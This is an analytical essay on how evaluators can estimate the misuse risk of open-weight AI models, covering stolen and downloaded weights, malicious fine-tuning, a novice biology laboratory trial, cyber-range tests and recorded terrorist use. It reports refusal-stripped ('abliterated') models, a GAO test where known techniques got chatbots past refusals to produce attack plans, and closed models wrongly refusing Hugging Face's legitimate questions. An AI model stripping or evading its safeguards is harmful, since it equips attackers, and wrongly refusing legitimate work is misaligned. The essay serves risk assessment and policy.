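A state that steals a model's weights and a novice who downloads a modified copy both have the model without its developer's controls, but the same test result predicts very different things about what each could do with it.

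In their work on securing weights, Nevo and colleagues describe weights as the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing, which a thief could exploit without having paid for them. According to Irregular, they also estimate how feasible each line of attack is for different categories of attacker. An evaluator could use such estimates to decide which attacker's budget to assume, which for well-protected weights would be a state's.

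Almost any published result is only a lower bound on what a state could get a model to do. A state may have classified data, its own weapons specialists and more computing power than the evaluator, and it can keep working on the model for years. A government agency with similar resources might come close to establishing an upper bound, but a company or university that tests a model for a few weeks can't credibly claim to have tried harder than a state would.

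There appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights, though a developer might not notice a theft or might not disclose it. Companies have documented copying by distillation, in which a developer sends another company's model many requests and trains its own model on the answers. Just Security, a national security law site, describes Chinese companies doing this. It reports that in 2024 Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API, and that disclosures in February 2026 documented distillation on an industrial scale. Some American commentators call this theft, but distillation does not give the copier the original weights. The copier trains an imitation with its own weights, so fine-tuning the original does not measure what the imitation can do.

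There is therefore little experience against which to check predictions about stolen weights. There is plenty with downloaded weights, and it suggests that a novice's own budget hardly matters, because other people quickly post modified versions. ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*, which summarises a report by Tech Against Terrorism, says that people took more than 24 days on average to post an abliterated version of a new open-weight model in 2024, and now take under three. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that the organisation found altered builds of an Alibaba model within a day of its release and ran one on a laptop.

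The evaluator should therefore compare its own effort with that of the most capable person who will share the result. A numerical example shows how much difference sharing makes. Suppose an evaluator has done well enough that any one outside team has only a 5% chance of beating its score. If 50 teams work on the published model independently, the chance that at least one of them will beat it is

1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 92%.

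Teams that copy each other's methods aren't independent, so the real chance would be lower. But a result that looks like a safe upper limit on what each attacker could do separately can be a poor limit for all of them together.

What attackers could do also depends on which modified models other people share. In late September 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised their models as uncensored or free of safeguards, according to CBS News. Removing refusals takes fewer resources than training a model in a hazardous subject, and these repositories advertise only the removal of refusals. The score of the anti-refusal version is therefore the more realistic prediction for novices until somebody publishes a model with the specialised training. The score after that training then becomes relevant to them.

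### From test scores to laboratory work

Most tests of hazardous biology use written questions, but making a pathogen takes laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best available evidence on whether test scores predict performance in the laboratory. It describes a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

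The participants attempted five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked alone, received goals but no protocols, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). One more success in the group with models would have made the rates almost equal.

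The trial had too few successes to estimate the size of the effect precisely. Hong and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio, the range of true values reasonably compatible with their data. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, that range corresponds to 1.6% to 17% for novices who also have a model, so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

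The interval includes the effects that people expected before the trial. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a ratio of 2.1. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, a ratio of 2.3. The trial therefore does not prove that the models gave no help. It does clearly show that the work was much harder than almost everyone had thought, since only nine of the 153 participants completed it.

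The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The people with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the later tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that having a model multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

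The trial helps interpret OpenAI's results because participants could use o3, the closed model OpenAI compared with gpt-oss. After malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss was generally no better than o3 at biology. If o3 and models of similar or greater strength made such a small visible difference to novices, a fine-tuned gpt-oss probably would not have made a novice much more likely to succeed in the laboratory either. The comparison is loose because participants could switch between several companies' models, some newer than o3.

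Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between high test scores and poor laboratory results. Specialists write the test questions in technical language and can tell when an answer is wrong, which novices often can't. The models frequently suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the cloning task, and the people using them requested the right materials no more often than the other group did. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells in a way that text can't.

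The other explanation is that the participants didn't get the best out of the models. They had only four hours of training in using them, and 40% never uploaded a picture of their work. More practised users might have done better, though participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

The trial supplied the laboratory and materials and treated each task separately, so an unaided novice would probably do worse in reality. But a real attacker might have a model that had been fine-tuned or connected to specialised tools, whereas the trial used ordinary mid-2025 products with their safety classifiers turned off and neither of those additions. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", a phrase they take from OpenAI's gpt-oss paper.

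A government could test the premise directly by giving one group a fine-tuned model and another the released version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 6.6% to 13.2%, the test would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as in this trial, based on the standard formula for comparing two proportions. Counting completed steps instead of completed projects would reduce that number, and the 22-step analysis suggests it would also reveal more.

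For novices in biology, test scores probably exaggerate how much a model helps. The exaggeration should be smaller for trained biologists, who can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. Tests that only check compliance resemble real tasks even less. For instance, Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark records whether a model supplies the requested answer, but CBS News notes that it doesn't test whether anyone could use that answer.

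### From test scores to real networks

Cyber tests resemble the real task much more closely, because the model can carry out the attack itself. One of UK AISI's exercises, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

But the simulated networks are easier to attack than well-defended real ones. They have no staff trying to stop the intruder and no defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. A high score may therefore overstate what the model could do to a bank but still be a fair guide to what it could do to a small business with poorly maintained computers.

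Low scores can also be misleading. When a model stalls partway through an exercise, UK AISI can't tell from the model's progress alone whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. A human attacker could keep track of the plan for the model, but couldn't always make up for missing skill. The institute treats these exercises as weaker evidence than its 70 shorter tasks, partly because it has fewer exercises.

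### What the attacker lacks

Even accurate help adds little if the attacker already has it or is stuck on something else. Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that a lack of capability has historically held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation. If so, a model that supplies expertise could matter a great deal. But capability also includes money, materials, equipment, practice and the ability to avoid arrest, and a model can help with some of these much more than others.

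The number of steps a model helps with can matter more than how much it helps with any one of them. For example, if an attacker has a 40% chance of completing each step of a five-step attack, and failing any step ends the attempt, the chance of success is 0.4<sup>5</sup>, or about 1%. A model that raises the chance at one step to 80% doubles the overall chance to about 2%. A model that does the same at all five steps raises the overall chance to 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%.

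Biology is closer to the case where the model helps with one or two steps. In her interview with RAND, Guerra describes technical, operational and motivational barriers along the whole path to a biological attack. Some, such as screening by the companies that make DNA to order, don't depend on what the attacker knows. Even a fine-tuned model that answers every question perfectly doesn't remove those barriers, so a rise in its test score may mean a much smaller rise in the chance of an attack.

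In cybersecurity, software can carry out far more of the steps. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems within hours. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* cites people familiar with the matter, who said a talented hacker would typically need a couple of weeks. The case shows that a model can carry out an attack as well as advise on one, without any step equivalent to laboratory work. However, these were closed models running without their usual safeguards, so the case does not show what a modified open-weight model can do.

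The same help is also worth more to some people than to others. Guerra thinks safeguards on models might stop a lone actor but would not by themselves slow a sophisticated state with a biological weapons programme. Such a state already has experts, and a stolen model might save them time without giving them anything they couldn't have worked out. A lone actor has much more to gain from expert advice but, as the laboratory trial suggests, may be unable to use it. The people in between, such as a trained biologist without experience of pathogens, may gain the most, though neither the trial nor the usual tests cover them.

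Attackers may also get similar help from ordinary products. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a covert test of four leading chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four refused at first. After the investigators used known techniques to get round the refusals, each produced what the GAO considered a viable attack plan in under 12 hours, as Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* describes. For this kind of planning, a modified open-weight model may offer little that a determined user can't get from a closed one. However, the GAO assessed the plans only on paper. A closed model's developer can also watch for such requests and ban the user.

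Evaluators can also test for the wrong kind of help. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, a researcher reports on interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram, who described using leading AI systems since 2023 to operate captured weapons, learn from failed attacks and improve their security. A test of knowledge about pathogens would not have predicted any of these uses. The researcher thinks they made the group more dangerous, though they fell short of catastrophic.

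The premise therefore biases the estimate upwards when the attacker is limited by something other than knowledge, as is often the case in biology, or can get the same help elsewhere. It biases the estimate downwards when the attacker wants a kind of help that nobody thought to test.

### How long an estimate lasts

People can learn to do more with published weights even though the weights don't change. Attackers can use any method that existed when the evaluator ran the tests, plus everything invented since. Software that lets a model use tools or divide a job among several copies keeps improving, and new training methods can get more out of the same weights for the same money. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that help from other models can make an open-weight model more capable of harmful tasks after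 its release. For a fixed budget *B*, *C*(*B*) can therefore rise over time but not fall, and an old estimate will tend to be too low.

Harm does not have to rise with capability. Companies repair the software flaws that a model can exploit, and defenders can use better models to find other flaws before attackers do. Uplift can fall even as capability grows, because it depends on what else attackers could use. In an invented example, an attacker can score 60 with the released model and 40 with the next best tool. A year later, better methods have raised the first score to 70, but a newer model that anyone can download scores 68. The attacker can do more with the released model than before, but losing it would now lower the score by only 2 points, down from 20.

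How soon this happens depends largely on how quickly open-weight models improve. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that they lag the frontier by four to seven months in cybersecurity. The estimate is a range because GLM-5.2 was four months behind on shorter tasks and almost seven on simulated networks. DeepSeek V4-Pro did relatively worse on the simulated networks, where it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had never been at the frontier of hacking ability.

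Officials can use the lag to predict what capabilities attackers will have. An evaluator who tests a helpful-only version of the best closed model in January has a rough forecast of what open-weight models will be able to do by the summer. UK AISI describes the interval as time for defenders to prepare. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper, who led the review of technical problems in managing open-weight models, puts the general lag at about six months. He thinks an open-weight model could match the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026.

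The forecast could easily be wrong by several months. The institute compared only a few models and warned that open-weight developers might not reproduce the large jump that closed models made in April. The evidence since then is mixed. Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models in July, but the American agency estimated that GLM-5.3, released in August, lagged by about four months. UK AISI also says its results can't support conclusions about other subjects, so they can't be used to estimate the lag in biology.

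The institute measured the models largely as their developers released them. If an attacker's fine-tuning improves an open-weight model, the actual lag will be shorter than the published one. Four months is a central estimate for the best open models on narrow tasks, so officials who use the lag as a deadline can't count on having that long.

A published estimate should include its date and list the tools and methods the evaluator used, so that readers can judge how outdated it is.

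### Evidence of real misuse

If modified open-weight models were already helping attackers a great deal, some of that help should be visible, but almost none is visible for terrorism. CBS News reports that the only evidence Tech Against Terrorism found of terrorists or extremist groups using the models was one extremist chatbot. According to ENTER.CO, a neo-Nazi built the chatbot from a model without safeguards and charged people for access.

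The same organisation, Tech Against Terrorism (2026), says its incident tracker contains more than 30 public cases in which AI played a part in a plot or attack. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports that more than 70 people died in these cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools. In one case, a car bomb killed at least a dozen people near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. A member of the group behind it had used ChatGPT and YouTube for research. The finding of almost no use presumably refers to modified models, since these cases would contradict it if it covered all AI models.

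Most of the known cases therefore seem to involve products that anyone can open in a browser. The former Boko Haram members also described using major frontier systems. This fits the argument of Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026), published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy. They contend that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many anticipated threats remain hypothetical and reflect speculation about worst cases more than demonstrated use.

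Their argument is a good reason to doubt that a small group will soon run its own reinforcement learning on a huge model. It is less reassuring about models that somebody else has already altered. An abliterated model can be free to download and may run on a laptop, so it is cheap and accessible. But it may not be reliable, and closed chatbots are easier to use and usually more capable. A group that can get what it needs from a closed chatbot has no reason to switch, but stronger safeguards on those chatbots could give it one.

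The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence than it looks, because private use of a model is hard to detect. A developer can search its records for suspicious requests to a closed model, but someone who runs a model on their own computer leaves no such records, and investigators may learn of it only if they seize the machine. If ten groups had used modified models, and each had a one in ten chance of becoming publicly known, the chance of seeing at most one case would be 74%. With a hundred groups, it would be well under 0.1%. On these assumptions, the finding is good evidence against widespread use by terrorists but only weak evidence against occasional use.

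The finding also covers only terrorism. Criminals already use altered open-weight image generators to make child sexual abuse material, so the absence of terrorist cases doesn't show that modified models go unused. A large number of downloads doesn't prove harm either. Yacine Jernite, who leads Hugging Face's work on machine learning and society, told CBS News that "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful", because refusals can block legitimate work. Hugging Face itself used Chinese open-weight models to investigate the July break-in, because closed models had misclassified its questions as an attack.

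Past misuse may be a poor guide to the next few years, because open-weight models came close to the frontier in hacking only in the summer of 2026, while the cases in the tracker go back further. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, makes nine falsifiable predictions and examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to an attack. It defines a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

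Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the first such event will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. This prediction excludes only well-protected closed models, so it could be correct even if no attacker ever fine-tuned a model. He names three ways of misusing an open-weight model: using it as released, modifying it, or downloading a version that someone else has modified. Malicious fine-tuning directly tests the second and, once people share their modified models, the third. An evaluator can test the first using only the released model.

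Glazzard and colleagues and the Belfer researchers disagree mainly about how far to rely on the historical record. A history of simple methods and few confirmed cases supports a low estimate for the near future. Rapid improvement in open-weight models supports a higher one, especially for cyberattacks, where Casper thinks the events of 2026 have been convincing. He is less certain about biology and chemistry, where there is less open research, and says "we don't know what, maximally solicited, these capabilities really might be". Fine-tuning by evaluators could reduce that uncertainty about the models, but reducing the uncertainty about attackers would require trials with people and better records of actual misuse.
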